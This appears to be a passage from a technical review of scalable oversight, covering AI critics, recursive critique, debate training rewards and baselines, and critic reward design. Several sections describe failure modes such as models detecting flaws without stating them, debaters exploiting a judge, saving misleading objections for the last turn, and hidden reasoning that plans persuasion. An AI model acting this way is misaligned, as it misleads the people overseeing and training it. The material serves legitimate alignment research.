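Assisted labellers found about 50 per cent more flaws than unassisted labellers in roughly the same time. They found at least one flaw in 78 per cent of the model's summaries and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 54 per cent and 5.6 for labellers working alone. To test whether people were simply accepting bad critiques from the model, Saunders and colleagues asked the writers of the misleading summaries to check the results. Assisted labellers had found the planted flaw 45 per cent of the time, and unassisted labellers 27 per cent. The writers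 considered 71 per cent of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73 per cent of the others, so the extra flaws were mostly real.

Most of them were also minor, and people did not find the task very hard even without help. A less prominent result matters more for training. Saunders and colleagues first tried to help labellers choose the better of two answers, the kind of label RLHF often uses. Critiques written by people made these choices more accurate, as judged against a panel of five people, but the model's critiques produced only small gains that could have been noise. A longer list of flaws improves the training signal only if it also improves the ratings or comparisons that the reward model learns from. Saunders and colleagues did not train a summariser on the assisted evaluations, so they could not test this directly. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of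 AI, notes that other researchers have found that the benefits of human-AI collaboration depend heavily on the task.

### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

A critic can help only with flaws that it puts into words. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared three abilities of the same model: generating answers, discriminating good answers from bad ones, and critiquing them. They put all three on one scale by measuring the quality of the answers each ability leads to:

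- *Generation* (G) is the average quality of a single answer.
- *Discrimination* (D) is the average quality when the model writes two answers and keeps the one it scores as less likely to contain a flaw.
- *Critique* (C) is the average quality when the model writes two answers and a critique of each, a person judges how valid and severe the critiques are, and the answer with the milder critique wins.

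The difference D − C measures how much better the model's scores separate good answers from bad ones than its critiques do. For example, suppose one summary contains an invented date and the other is sound. The model gives the first an 80 per cent chance of containing a flaw and the second 30 per cent, so its scores correctly favour the sound summary. But its critique of the first mentions only a spelling mistake. That criticism is valid but trivial, and a person who reads it may keep the summary with the invented date. In one of the paper's random samples, a summary of Mike Pompeo's views on human rights, all five of the model's distinct critiques were about the misspelt word "principals".

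On the summarisation task, models were better at discrimination than at critique. The gap stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest, even though larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own answers, which were harder to criticise. The gap was positive on a logic puzzle but negative on addition and reading-comprehension questions. Saunders and colleagues suspect that the negative gaps come from the measurement, because C includes an outside check of each critique while D relies on the model alone.

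If a model detects flaws but does not state them, an evaluator who relies on its critiques will approve flawed answers, and training will reinforce them. Saunders and colleagues describe a worse case, in which the model is weaker at critique than at generation, so it can write good answers but cannot always explain why other answers are worse. Training against its critiques would favour answers that look good to people but aren't.

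Using the discriminator's score as the reward could miss flaws that people don't know about, even if it seems simpler, because the discriminator learns from human labels. If nobody knows about a certain kind of security hole, for example, no label will mark the code that contains it. A critic could point to the hole, and a person could then confirm that it is there.

The gap does not prove that the model can identify particular flaws but leaves them out of its critiques, because a discriminator may guess that a summary is bad from the style of a careless writer. A discriminator's verdict can also understate what a model can find. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) found that critics still caught an inserted bug about 54 per cent of the time in the tenth of cases where its largest discriminator was most confidently wrong about whether the code contained one. *Critique-RL* (2025) treats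 discrimination and critique as separate skills and trains a critic first to tell good answers from bad and then to give helpful feedback.

### Critiques of critiques

Critics make mistakes, so their critiques need checking too. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, propose that critiquing a critique is easier than writing the original critique, and that this also holds at higher levels of critique. For example, a critique of a long proof has already picked out the key steps, so the next reader has less to check.

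In their experiments, two participants answer a multiple-choice question and explain their reasoning. A critic reads both responses and gives an answer with reasons. A second-order critic reads the two responses and two critiques and does the same, and a third-order critic also reads two second-order critiques. The critic at every level answers the original question and has more material than the one before, so accuracy could rise even if judging a critique were no easier than writing one.

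Wen and colleagues address part of this problem by comparing each level with an equal-effort majority vote at lower levels. A second-order critique counts as five units of work: two responses, two critiques and the second-order critique itself. They recruited 32 graduates for the first experiment, in which people judged other people's work on five sets of 64 exam questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

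| Questions | Response | Critique | Critique of critique | Best vote at equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 84.9 |

Accuracy rose at every step, and in four of the five sets a critique of a critique took less time than an original response. But in every set except mathematics, the advantage over voting was at most one question (about 1.6 percentage points). Third-order critiques, which Wen and colleagues tried on two sets, reached 67.2 per cent in English and 93.8 per cent in mathematics, two or three questions ahead of the best vote in each. Earlier critiques clearly help people find the right answer, but most of the benefit over a single response could come from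 pooling several people's work.

The second experiment is closer to supervising a stronger model. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, wrote the responses and lower-level critiques, and people made the final judgement. The questions were harder, and the models were better at them than the participants. People working alone answered 43.8 per cent of the mathematics questions and 34.4 per cent of the English questions correctly, while the larger model got 63.3 and 65.6 per cent. When people critiqued the larger model's responses, they got 68.8 and 67.2 per cent, better than either alone.

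The recursive part of the hypothesis, that each level is easier than the last, did less well here. When people judged the larger model's critiques instead of its responses, their accuracy rose slightly in mathematics, to 70.3 per cent, but fell in English to 64.1 per cent, below the accuracy of the critiques themselves. Going up another level lowered accuracy in three of the four combinations of model and subject. These changes amount to one to five questions, so they may be noise, but they give the hypothesis little support. Wen and colleagues also removed questions that a model always got wrong, although oversight matters most when a person would see only wrong answers from the model.

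In the third experiment, models filled every role, and in most settings their critiques did little to improve on their first responses. Wen and colleagues then examined questions that a model answered correctly in some attempts but in fewer than 70 per cent of them. On these questions, the accuracy of a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters rose on competition mathematics from 31.7 per cent to 34.6, 35.2 and 35.9 per cent over the three levels of critique. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, its accuracy rose from 25.7 to 39.6 per cent with the first level, then fell to 37.9 with the second and rose to 38.7 with the third. This selection favours critiques, because it leaves out most of the questions on which a critic could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

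### Errors across levels

Leike and colleagues left open whether a helper's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next agent. They hope for an argument like mathematical induction, in which the whole chain is aligned if the first agent is aligned and an aligned helper always makes it possible to train an aligned successor. With imperfect helpers, the argument requires some bound on how errors grow. If each level kept 95 per cent of what the previous one got right and repaired nothing, about 77 per cent would be left after five levels.

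Leike and colleagues suggest that groups of agents, or agents trained to look for mistakes, could reduce errors along the way. This requires a helper that can recover when its inputs are wrong, but the models Wen and colleagues tested rarely did. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model gave the right answer in 13.6 per cent of its critiques when both responses were wrong, in 4.8 per cent of its second-order critiques when both critiques were wrong, and in 2.7 per cent of cases at the third level. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model never exceeded 1.6 per cent when both inputs were wrong. When one input was right and the other wrong, the two models gave the right answer between 42 and 56 per cent of the time, about as often as picking an input at random would.

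These critics were untrained and made ordinary mistakes. Training could add reward hacking, as in the flood report with its old data. Neither Saunders and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues trained a proposer on the verdicts of assisted evaluators, so their experiments don't measure this effect. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) did train a strong model using critiques from a weak critic. The strong model improved during training, and the quality of the critiques proved central. The paper argues that critiquing is more manageable for a weak supervisor than labelling or judging, but a supervisor still needs a way to tell good critiques from bad ones.

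A chain of critiques, however long, settles whether an answer is correct only if someone can tell whether the last critique is sound. Suppose one critic calls an answer wrong and a second calls that critique mistaken. If the process stops there, the answer stands, but a third critic might reverse the result again. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of methods for overseeing AI agents, likewise describes recursive reward modelling as resting ultimately on human judgement.

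The final judgement can be hard. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to solve climate change. Evaluating it may raise difficult economic questions, and answering those may require predicting the effects of climate change, which leads back towards the original problem. Obfuscated arguments are also a problem, since a critic can't point out a flaw it can't find.

### Who chooses what to examine next

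In theory, recursive reward modelling and debate are equally powerful, since an extra level of assistance extends the range of questions a person can settle, just as an extra turn of debate does. Leike and colleagues even allow the agents in their hierarchy to be copies of one model playing against each other. In practice, the two methods differ in who decides which part of an answer to check.

In debate, the opponent chooses which points to examine, and its reward depends on finding one that will persuade the judge. In recursive reward modelling, the user chooses by dividing the evaluation into tasks for the assistants. In Wen and colleagues' scheme, each critic picks its own points but has no stake in the outcome, and it can reject both inputs or accept an answer they share. Wen and colleagues compare their method to a depth-first search, which follows one line of argument downwards, as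 debate does. Dividing up a task, by contrast, means covering all its parts.

In the flood report, an opponent could win by pointing out the old data even if nobody had thought to ask how old the sources were. But it could also win with a misleading complaint about sound data, if the judge believed it. An assistant that the user rewards for useful help is not directly rewarded when the report gets a low score, though it may still learn to report flaws that only look real.

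People also judge different things under the two methods. In the simplest form of debate that Saunders and colleagues describe, a person judges only the critique, and the answer passes if the critique is unhelpful. With recursive reward modelling, a person reads the critiques and then rates the answer. Saunders and colleagues simulated the debate version on pairs of honest and misleading summaries, using a model to predict whether a person would find a critique helpful. Sampling more critiques and keeping the best one improved the choice between summaries, but it never did as well as the model's direct estimate of whether a summary contained a flaw.

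They suspected that the helpfulness score favoured valid but petty complaints, and that a severity score would work better. They concluded that debate might be harder to get working at first because it needs a reliable model of which critiques matter, whereas a person who reads several critiques before rating an answer can ignore the trivial ones.

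## How one training run assigns and trains the roles

Debate training repeats one short procedure many times. With one critique per solution and a frozen judge, a training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a question from the training set.
2. Give the policy the proposer's prompt and sample several proposals.
3. Give the policy the critic's prompt with the question and one of the proposals, and sample a critique. Do this for every proposal.
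4. Show the judge the question, a proposal and its critique, and ask several times whether the proposer wins.
5. Turn the votes into a reward for the proposer and a reward for the critic.
6. Compare each reward with the rewards of other responses in the same role. The difference is the response's advantage.
7. Adjust the weights so that responses with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

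A real step does this for many questions at once and makes a single update from all of them.

### From votes to rewards

If the judge votes for the proposer k times out of V, the rewards are

proposer's reward = k / V

critic's reward = 1 − k / V.

In the runs by Kenton and colleagues, V is 8, so a six-to-two vote gives the rewards of 0.75 and 0.25 mentioned earlier. Averaging repeated votes makes the reward less random. If the judge would accept a proposal half the time, a single vote has a standard deviation of 0.5, while the average of eight votes has one of about 0.18. Averaging doesn't correct an error that the judge makes every time, because all eight votes come from the same model reading the same exchange.

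Penalties then change some of these rewards. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and subtracted an amount proportional to the number of words over the limit. A response without a properly marked section of private reasoning received a reward of −1, regardless of the judge's assessment.

### From rewards to advantages

The simplest advantage is the GRPO formula without its division by the standard deviation:

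advantage = reward − mean reward of the group.

Suppose four proposals for the same question earn rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The mean is 0.5, so the advantages are 0.5, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.5. The mean is a *baseline*, an estimate of how well the policy usually does on this question. If all four proposals had earned 1, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the question.

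The weights then move in the direction

average of [advantage × ∇ log π(response | prompt)],

where π(response | prompt) is the probability that the policy gives this response to this prompt, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that raises that probability fastest. A negative advantage reverses the direction. GRPO and similar algorithms also limit how much the policy gains from changing a response's probability in one update.

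A penalty for bad formatting changes the advantage of every proposal in the group. If the last of the four proposals had broken the format and received a reward of −1, the mean would drop to 0.25 and the advantages would be 0.75, 0.5, 0 and −1.25. The proposal that won only a quarter of the votes would no longer count as worse than average. So early in training, when format errors are most likely, much of the signal may be about format.

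In the original example, GRPO's division by the standard deviation, about 0.40, turns 0.5 into 1.26. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) notes that this step has repeatedly made training more stable. But when a judge's votes are partly random, the division can also magnify chance differences. If two proposals score 0.5 and two score 0.625, they differ by one vote in eight, which chance could easily produce. After the division, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if two had scored 0 and two had scored 1.

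### Why each role has its own baseline

The proposer and the critic rarely win equally often. Suppose four proposals earn 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.75, and their critiques earn 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.25. If the algorithm pooled all eight rewards, the baseline would be 0.5, so every proposal would get a positive advantage, including the two weaker ones, and every critique would get a negative one, including the two that won some votes. With separate baselines of 0.875 for proposals and 0.125 for critiques, the better responses in each role get an advantage of +0.125 and the worse ones get −0.125.

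Averaged over very many samples, the pooled version's update would still point in the right direction, because making every response more likely by the same factor leaves their proportions unchanged. In a batch of realistic size, though, most of the update would be noise. In the example, 90 per cent of the average squared advantage comes from the gap between the roles and 10 per cent from differences within each role.

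Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, analysed the same problem in teams of cooperating models. They show that a pooled baseline scales the average squared size of a role's update by roughly

(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²,

where μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in role k, and μ and σ are those of all rewards together. If a role's mean is far from the overall mean, its updates can become very large and destabilise training. In a debate with equal numbers of proposals and critiques and no penalties, the two roles mirror each other and this factor is exactly 1. Pooling then drowns the signal without making the updates larger. Penalties or unequal numbers of turns break the symmetry, so the updates can grow as well.

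Feng and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter model as both solver and verifier, with rewards from an answer checker. Using a separate mean and standard deviation for each role, they raised the average score on mathematics benchmarks from 57.8 to 62.3 per cent.

Evidence from opposed players comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, who trained models by self-play on noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a negotiation game. They keep a running average b of the rewards for each role in each game and update it after every match:

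b ← αb + (1 − α) × reward

advantage = reward − b.

The constant α sets how slowly the average changes. The player who moves first in noughts and crosses wins more often, and the running average corrects for this advantage so the algorithm doesn't reward it as skill. Without it, the model's written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its score on general reasoning benchmarks fell from 44 to 40 per cent. With role baselines, the score rose from 40 to 47 per cent. The run without role baselines used no baseline at all, but a single baseline pooled across roles would have been zero anyway, because rewards in these games sum to zero. The rules of the games decided who won, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with a fallible judge.

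### Branching from a shared prefix

Separate baselines solve only part of the problem for critics, because a critique's reward also depends on the proposal it answers. A careless critique of a wrong solution may earn 0.75 while a careful critique of a nearly flawless solution earns 0.25, so comparing the two rewards mostly measures the difference in quality between the proposals.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stronger-MAS* that responses are comparable only if they answer an identical prompt, and a critic's prompt includes the proposal. If the algorithm samples eight complete debates in parallel, the eight proposals share a prompt but each critique has a different one. Each critique is then the only member of its group, so its reward equals the group average and its advantage is zero. A developer can still compare critiques of different proposals to the same question, but the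 comparison is noisier.

Kenton and colleagues solve this with a method they call *prefix-then-diverge*. For each question, the algorithm picks one turn of the debate at random. It generates all earlier turns once, as a fixed prefix, then samples several responses at the chosen turn and continues the debate from each one to a verdict. Only the responses at the chosen turn contribute to the update.

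For example, suppose the algorithm picks the critic's turn. It samples one proposal and four critiques of it, which earn rewards of 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. Subtracting the mean of 0.25 gives advantages of 0.25, 0, 0 and −0.25. All four critiques address the same proposal, so the differences in reward come from the critiques and from chance in the votes. For another question in the same batch, the algorithm picks the proposer's turn and compares several proposals, each with one critique. Both sets of responses update the same weights. A proposal's reward still depends partly on how good a critique it happened to receive.

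The method also saves compute. With groups of eight, a full tree would have eight proposals, 64 critiques (eight per proposal) and 512 judge votes per question. Branching at a single turn requires at most eight proposals, eight critiques and 64 votes.

Zhao and colleagues sample several responses at every turn and continue from the one with the highest reward. This works because tests or answer checkers score each turn immediately. A debate has no reward until the judge votes, so the same approach would require finishing a debate from each response before choosing one. It would also train the critic mainly on the proposals that the judge rated highest.

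Poor grouping can considerably reduce performance. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, an untrained team of a coder and a tester, built on an 8-billion-parameter model, solved 17.6 per cent of a set of programming-contest problems. Ordinary GRPO training reduced this to 10.3 per cent. Training with grouping by role and turn instead gave 18.1 per cent, so in this case better grouping prevented the loss but barely improved on the untrained team.

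### One set of weights or two

Kenton and colleagues train one model under two prompts, one for the proposer and one for the critic. Separate models would double the memory needed for the weights. Liu, Yu and colleagues also argue for sharing one model because whenever it improves in one role, it faces a stronger opponent in the other.

However, learning one role may interfere with learning the other. To keep debate training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter of that used in the single-player runs. The critic may also share the proposer's blind spots.

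Experiments with cooperating roles don't consistently favour either shared or separate weights. Feng and colleagues found that a separate solver and verifier did better than a shared model at 4 billion parameters (61.1 per cent compared with 59.0) but worse at 8 billion (60.7 compared with 62.3). Zhao and colleagues found that separate 1.7-billion-parameter models solved more problems than a shared one on a coding benchmark (24.0 per cent compared with 20.9) but fewer on a set of olympiad mathematics problems (35.2 compared with 39.6). They suggest that separate weights help when the roles require different skills, such as writing code and writing tests. Finding a flaw in a proof and avoiding one seem closer to a single skill, which would favour shared weights for debates about mathematics. But the two debaters have opposite goals, and these experiments didn't test how that affects a shared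 model.

Separate models give the developer more freedom. One can be smaller than the other, or learn at a different pace, as when Guan and Hou updated their prover only every fifth iteration. The roles can also train one after the other. *MADA-RL* (2026) first collects answers from models called generators and then trains a critic on them, with the advantage

critic's reward − 2 × share of the generators' answers that were correct.

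This critic gives its own answer and earns the most reward when it is right and the generators were wrong. The factor of 2 puts the baseline on the same scale as the reward for a correct answer. The algorithm computes the baseline when it collects the answers, so the critic trains against a fixed set of proposals, without the new mistakes that a proposer would learn in the meantime.

### Assigned and chosen sides

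In many debate experiments, the researchers decide who argues for what. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which tests debate without training the debaters, each debater receives one of two opposing statements and is told to defend it for three rounds without conceding. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters to argue assigned sides on reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers, so a debater had to defend the wrong answer half the time. They used a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses and doesn't compute advantages.

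Assigning sides guarantees a disagreement and lets researchers measure whether better debaters help the judge. But it can't directly teach a model to give better answers, because the model doesn't choose its answer. It also trains the model to defend claims it might label false if asked directly.

If the proposer chooses its own answer, the reward can favour correct answers, and the proposer's accuracy becomes a meaningful measure. In practice, the critic still always argues against the proposer, because its reward rises only when the proposer's falls. Kenton and colleagues tried two prompts for the critic. One told it to confirm solutions it found correct. The other told it never to suggest that a solution was correct, and to point the judge to the most doubtful part if it found no error. The rewards were the same under both prompts, and training led to the same adversarial behaviour.

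### One proposal or two

In the original game from 2018, both debaters state an answer and the judge picks a winner. Neither debater is assigned to attack, since either can win by being right. But two copies of a capable model will often give the same answer. They then have nothing important to dispute, so the judge has to choose on style or trivial details, and the reward trains the model to present its answers well.

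One remedy is to pair only proposals that differ. *Prepare Reasoning Language Models for Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes this approach for SDRL, which trains a model on pairs of its own solutions. This excludes questions where all the samples agree, even if they are all wrong. A critic reviewing a single proposal still has an incentive to look for an error that every sample shares.

Kenton and colleagues also tested a version with two competing solutions and no critic. The solution the judge preferred earned a reward of 1, and the other earned 0. The policy learned to exploit the judge faster than in ordinary consultancy.

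### Rebuttals and the order of turns

A protocol can end after the critique or let the proposer reply. Kenton and colleagues call these versions AB and ABA, after Alice (the proposer) and Bob (the critic). The reply gets the same reward as the opening solution because the judge gives one verdict on the whole exchange.

Extra turns divide the training effort further. If the algorithm picks the branching turn at random with equal probability, the share of branches that train the opening proposal falls as the debate gets longer:

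| Turn order | Last to speak | Share of branches at the opening proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal only (consultancy) | Proposer | All |
| Proposal, critique | Critic | 1/2 |
| Proposal, critique, rebuttal | Proposer | 1/3 |
| Proposal, critique, rebuttal, final critique | Critic | 1/4 |

Users of the finished model see only the opening proposal, so a rebuttal has to improve the verdicts enough to make up for this, and it may not. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate without training on code and logic problems. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening position, and rebuttals made the verdicts neither better nor worse. Kenton and colleagues saw no advantage from a rebuttal with their standard judge, but did see one with a weakened judge.

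The order of turns also creates a *last-mover advantage*. Nobody can answer the final statement, so whoever makes it can say things that a reply would have refuted. This helps bad arguments more than good ones. For example, a misleading objection might persuade the judge 70 per cent of the time if nobody answers it, but only 20 per cent of the time after a reply. Saving it for the final turn would raise its success rate by 50 percentage points. An objection that identifies a genuine, decisive error might persuade the judge 90 per cent of the time without a reply and 85 per cent with one, so the critic would gain only 5 points by waiting.

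This advantage comes from speaking last, so giving the proposer the last turn would transfer it to the proposer. Role baselines stop the algorithm from discouraging every proposal just because the critic tends to win, but they don't remove the advantage. A critic that holds back its objection still gets a higher reward than one that states it early, so training favours holding back.

*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* recommends borrowing from American policy debate, a competitive format for teams of two that is structured to prevent this tactic. Debating competitions often forbid new arguments in closing speeches, for example. A judge's prompt could include the same rule, but a weak judge might not recognise a new argument that the critic presents as an elaboration of an old one.

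Both sides can also speak simultaneously. In Arnesen and colleagues' format, each debater sees its opponent's statements only from earlier rounds. Neither side can answer the other's final statement, so neither has an advantage from speaking last, though both can still end with a misleading claim. In a proposer-critic debate, only the later rounds can work this way, because the critic first needs a proposal to respond to.

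The judge in such formats usually reads the whole exchange. Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a setup with a single linear transcript where, unlike in recursive debate, the judge doesn't have to focus on one decisive point. This makes the process less fragile, but some questions become extremely resource-intensive to settle and others perhaps impossible.

### Private reasoning

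In Kenton and colleagues' runs, both players reason privately before they write, and the opponent and the judge see only the visible response. This gives the judge less to read and lets the proposer explore approaches that fail without revealing its doubts to the critic. If the critic could read those doubts, the proposer would get more reward by not writing them down, and training would probably make its reasoning less candid.

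Hiding the proposer's reasoning prevents the critic and the judge from checking how it reached its answer. A proposer may find an answer by guessing from small cases and then present a tidy derivation, and the critic can attack only the derivation. If the training update covers the whole response, as it does in *SPIRAL*, it also makes a successful hidden plan for persuading the judge more likely, along with the argument that plan produced.

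### What a run costs

One published estimate puts 100 steps of debate training with a 30-billion-parameter model at about 250 dollars. Each step uses 64 questions with eight debates per question, or 512 debates. A debate has four visible turns, two of them preceded by private reasoning, and the model writes at most 768 tokens at a time. Per step, the two debaters read about 5 million tokens and write about 2 million, and the weight update processes about 4 million. At the prices of the time, this comes to

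5 × $0.12 + 2 × $0.30 + 4 × $0.36 = $2.64,

or roughly 2.50 dollars a step. The judge's own tokens are extra.

A single run is therefore cheap, but results vary between random seeds, so one run is weak evidence. Four settings with three repeats each would cost about $3,000. The cost is low partly because this model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token and because the responses are short. Turns ten times as long would cost about ten times as much.

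Debate also takes more training steps than consultancy to reach its best accuracy, which Kenton and colleagues expected because its learning rate was lower and its batches were divided.

Some researchers test protocols without training. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, sample several proposals and several critiques of each. In a search of this kind, each proposal keeps the score it gets against its most damaging critique, and the proposal with the highest remaining score wins. If one proposal scores 0.9 and 0.3 against two critiques and another scores 0.7 and 0.6, the second wins because its lower score is 0.6 and the first's is 0.3. Gould and colleagues think a protocol must pass this test for debate training to work, but that passing is not sufficient. The search can only choose among responses the untrained model already gives, whereas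 many small updates can lead a trained critic to tactics the original model would almost never try.

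## What critics are rewarded for

What a critic learns depends on how its reward is calculated. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, by Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI, shows a critic reviewing a short program that must open only files inside the folder "/safedir". The program checks whether a file's full path begins with "/safedir". The critic points out that this is insecure because files in a folder named "/safedir2" would also pass. It then complains that the program opens files only for reading, although the task does not ask for write access.

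The comment about folder names identifies a real security hole, while the complaint about reading is a quibble. A useful reward would be higher for the security hole than for the quibble, and zero for an invented flaw. To achieve this, researchers have tried rewarding critiques that match a known flaw, lead to a better revision, hold up when tested with an outside tool, or persuade a judge.

### Agreement with known flaws

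To reward a critic for finding a flaw, someone has to know what the flaw is. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to put bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. Their procedure had five steps:

1. A contractor adds a subtle bug to a program and describes it as if reporting it in a code review.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic model misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
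3. The contractor compares four critiques of the altered program, three from models and one based on the contractor's own description. The contractor notes whether each critique mentions the bug, misses other serious problems, quibbles or invents problems, and then rates its overall quality.
4. A reward model learns to predict the overall ratings.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the critic, called CriticGPT, to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

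The critic's reward is therefore a predicted human rating, not a direct check for the bug. Ratings are more reliable when the program has a known bug. Without one, contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, and critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse in automated tests.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family of 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than contractors did, even though they had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On programs with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time.

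CriticGPT also reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, contractors who read the critique found in 24 per cent of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6 per cent of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the critic, because the 24 per cent covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.

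A critic can catch more bugs by making more claims, but it then also invents more. McAleese and colleagues controlled this balance after training by generating 28 critiques for each program and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + c × number of passages criticised.

Suppose one critique criticises two passages and scores 3.0, while another criticises five and scores 2.4. With c = 0.1, the first wins by 3.2 to 2.9. With c = 0.3, the second wins by 3.9 to 3.6. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would produce the best training data, because finding out would have required a separate round of data collection and training for each. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and included fewer invented ones.

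The typical failure of this reward is a critic that learns to find the flaws people planted and neglects others. CriticGPT learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Planted bugs may also be easier to explain than the errors of a capable model. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help contractors choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a hard competition problem. Like Saunders and colleagues before them, McAleese and colleagues did not train a proposer on the assisted ratings, so they could only assume that catching more bugs would lead to a better proposer.

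When a program can check the original answer, one version of this reward takes less compute. The critic ends with a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" and earns 1 if the verdict matches the check and 0 otherwise. But a critic can call a wrong solution wrong for a bad reason and still earn 1. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) describes this as noise in the reward. To address it, the paper has a model correct the solution several times using the critique, and adds a second reward based on how those corrections turn out. This improved both the model's critiques and its own answers.

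### Improvement of the revised answer

Researchers used critiques in training before anyone rewarded a critic for writing them. In Constitutional AI (2022), Anthropic had a model answer harmful requests, criticise its answers against a written principle, and rewrite them. Anthropic then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. The critiques affected training only through these revisions, and the model was not separately rewarded for the quality of the critiques themselves.

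Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, reward the critic when the revision succeeds. In their method, called CTRL, a generator with fixed weights writes a program, the critic comments on it, and the generator revises it. The critic's reward is

R(revised program) = 1 if it passes all the tests, and 0 otherwise.

The critic writes several critiques of the same program, the generator makes one revision for each, and GRPO compares the results. Few critiques lead to a successful revision at first, so Xie and colleagues begin by fine-tuning the critic on critiques written with access to the test results.

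The critic and the generator both started as the same 32-billion-parameter model. On a set of competition problems, the generator solved 7.88 per cent on its own, 8.36 per cent after a critique from the untrained model, and 11.76 per cent after one from the trained critic. Five rounds of critique and revision raised this to 16.24 per cent. One round with the trained critic also raised the score of GPT-4o, a stronger generator not used in the critic's training, from 20.61 to 23.03 per cent.

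Much of the improvement came from breaking fewer correct programs. Revisions made with the untrained critic fixed 2.30 per cent of all programs and broke 1.82 per cent, while those made with the trained critic fixed 4.73 per cent and broke 0.85 per cent. Only 7.88 per cent of programs were correct to begin with, so the generator broke nearly a quarter of the correct ones with the untrained critic and about a ninth with the trained critic.

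The critic is rewarded only for what the tests measure. On a second set of problems, programs revised with the trained critic's help passed slightly more often than the originals, but 16.61 per cent of them ran out of time, compared with 10.54 per cent of the originals. The reward also doesn't distinguish a critique that locates an error from one that spells out a working program.

#### Critics that change too little or too much

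A critic trained on revisions can become too cautious or too eager. *Critique-RL* compares three ways to calculate the reward, where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

- *Revision reward:* R(revised answer).
- *Difference reward:* R(revised answer) − R(original answer).
- *Correction reward:* 1 if a wrong answer becomes right, 0.2 if a right answer stays right, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong.

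In tests on grade-school mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model, critics trained with the revision or difference reward protected correct answers but fixed too few wrong ones. The two rewards behave similarly because the term subtracted in the difference reward does not depend on the critique, so it never changes which of two critiques of the same answer earns more. The critic trained with the correction reward fixed more wrong answers but put more correct ones at risk.

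The correction reward encourages changes because it gives a penalty of only 0.2 for breaking a right answer. Suppose that advising a change fixes a wrong answer 30 per cent of the time and breaks a right answer 30 per cent of the time. Let q be the probability that the original answer is wrong. Under the revision reward, advising a change has an expected gain of 0.3q and an expected loss of 0.3(1 − q), so it is worthwhile only if q is above 1/2. Under the correction reward, the expected loss falls to 0.06(1 − q), so advising a change is worthwhile whenever q is above 1/6.

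None of these rewards directly teaches the critic to tell right answers from wrong ones. As training went on, the critic became better at judging one kind of answer and worse at judging the other. *Critique-RL* therefore rewards only correct verdicts in a first stage. In the second stage, the reward is

R(revised answer) + β × (1 if the verdict is correct, 0 otherwise),

where β sets the weight of the verdict, and a penalty keeps the critic close to the model from the first stage. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this brought gains of 9.02 per cent on tasks like those in training and 5.70 per cent on other tasks.

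Two other studies support training in stages. *RefCritic* (2025) found that adding a reward for successful revisions improved the revisions, and that training on verdicts first was an efficient way to improve the critic. In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), which trains models to build web pages, rewarding verdict accuracy worked better on one benchmark and rewarding helpfulness worked better on another. Using both rewards from the start worked less well than introducing them in stages, probably because a critic that cannot yet recognise a working page learns little from whether a revision succeeds.

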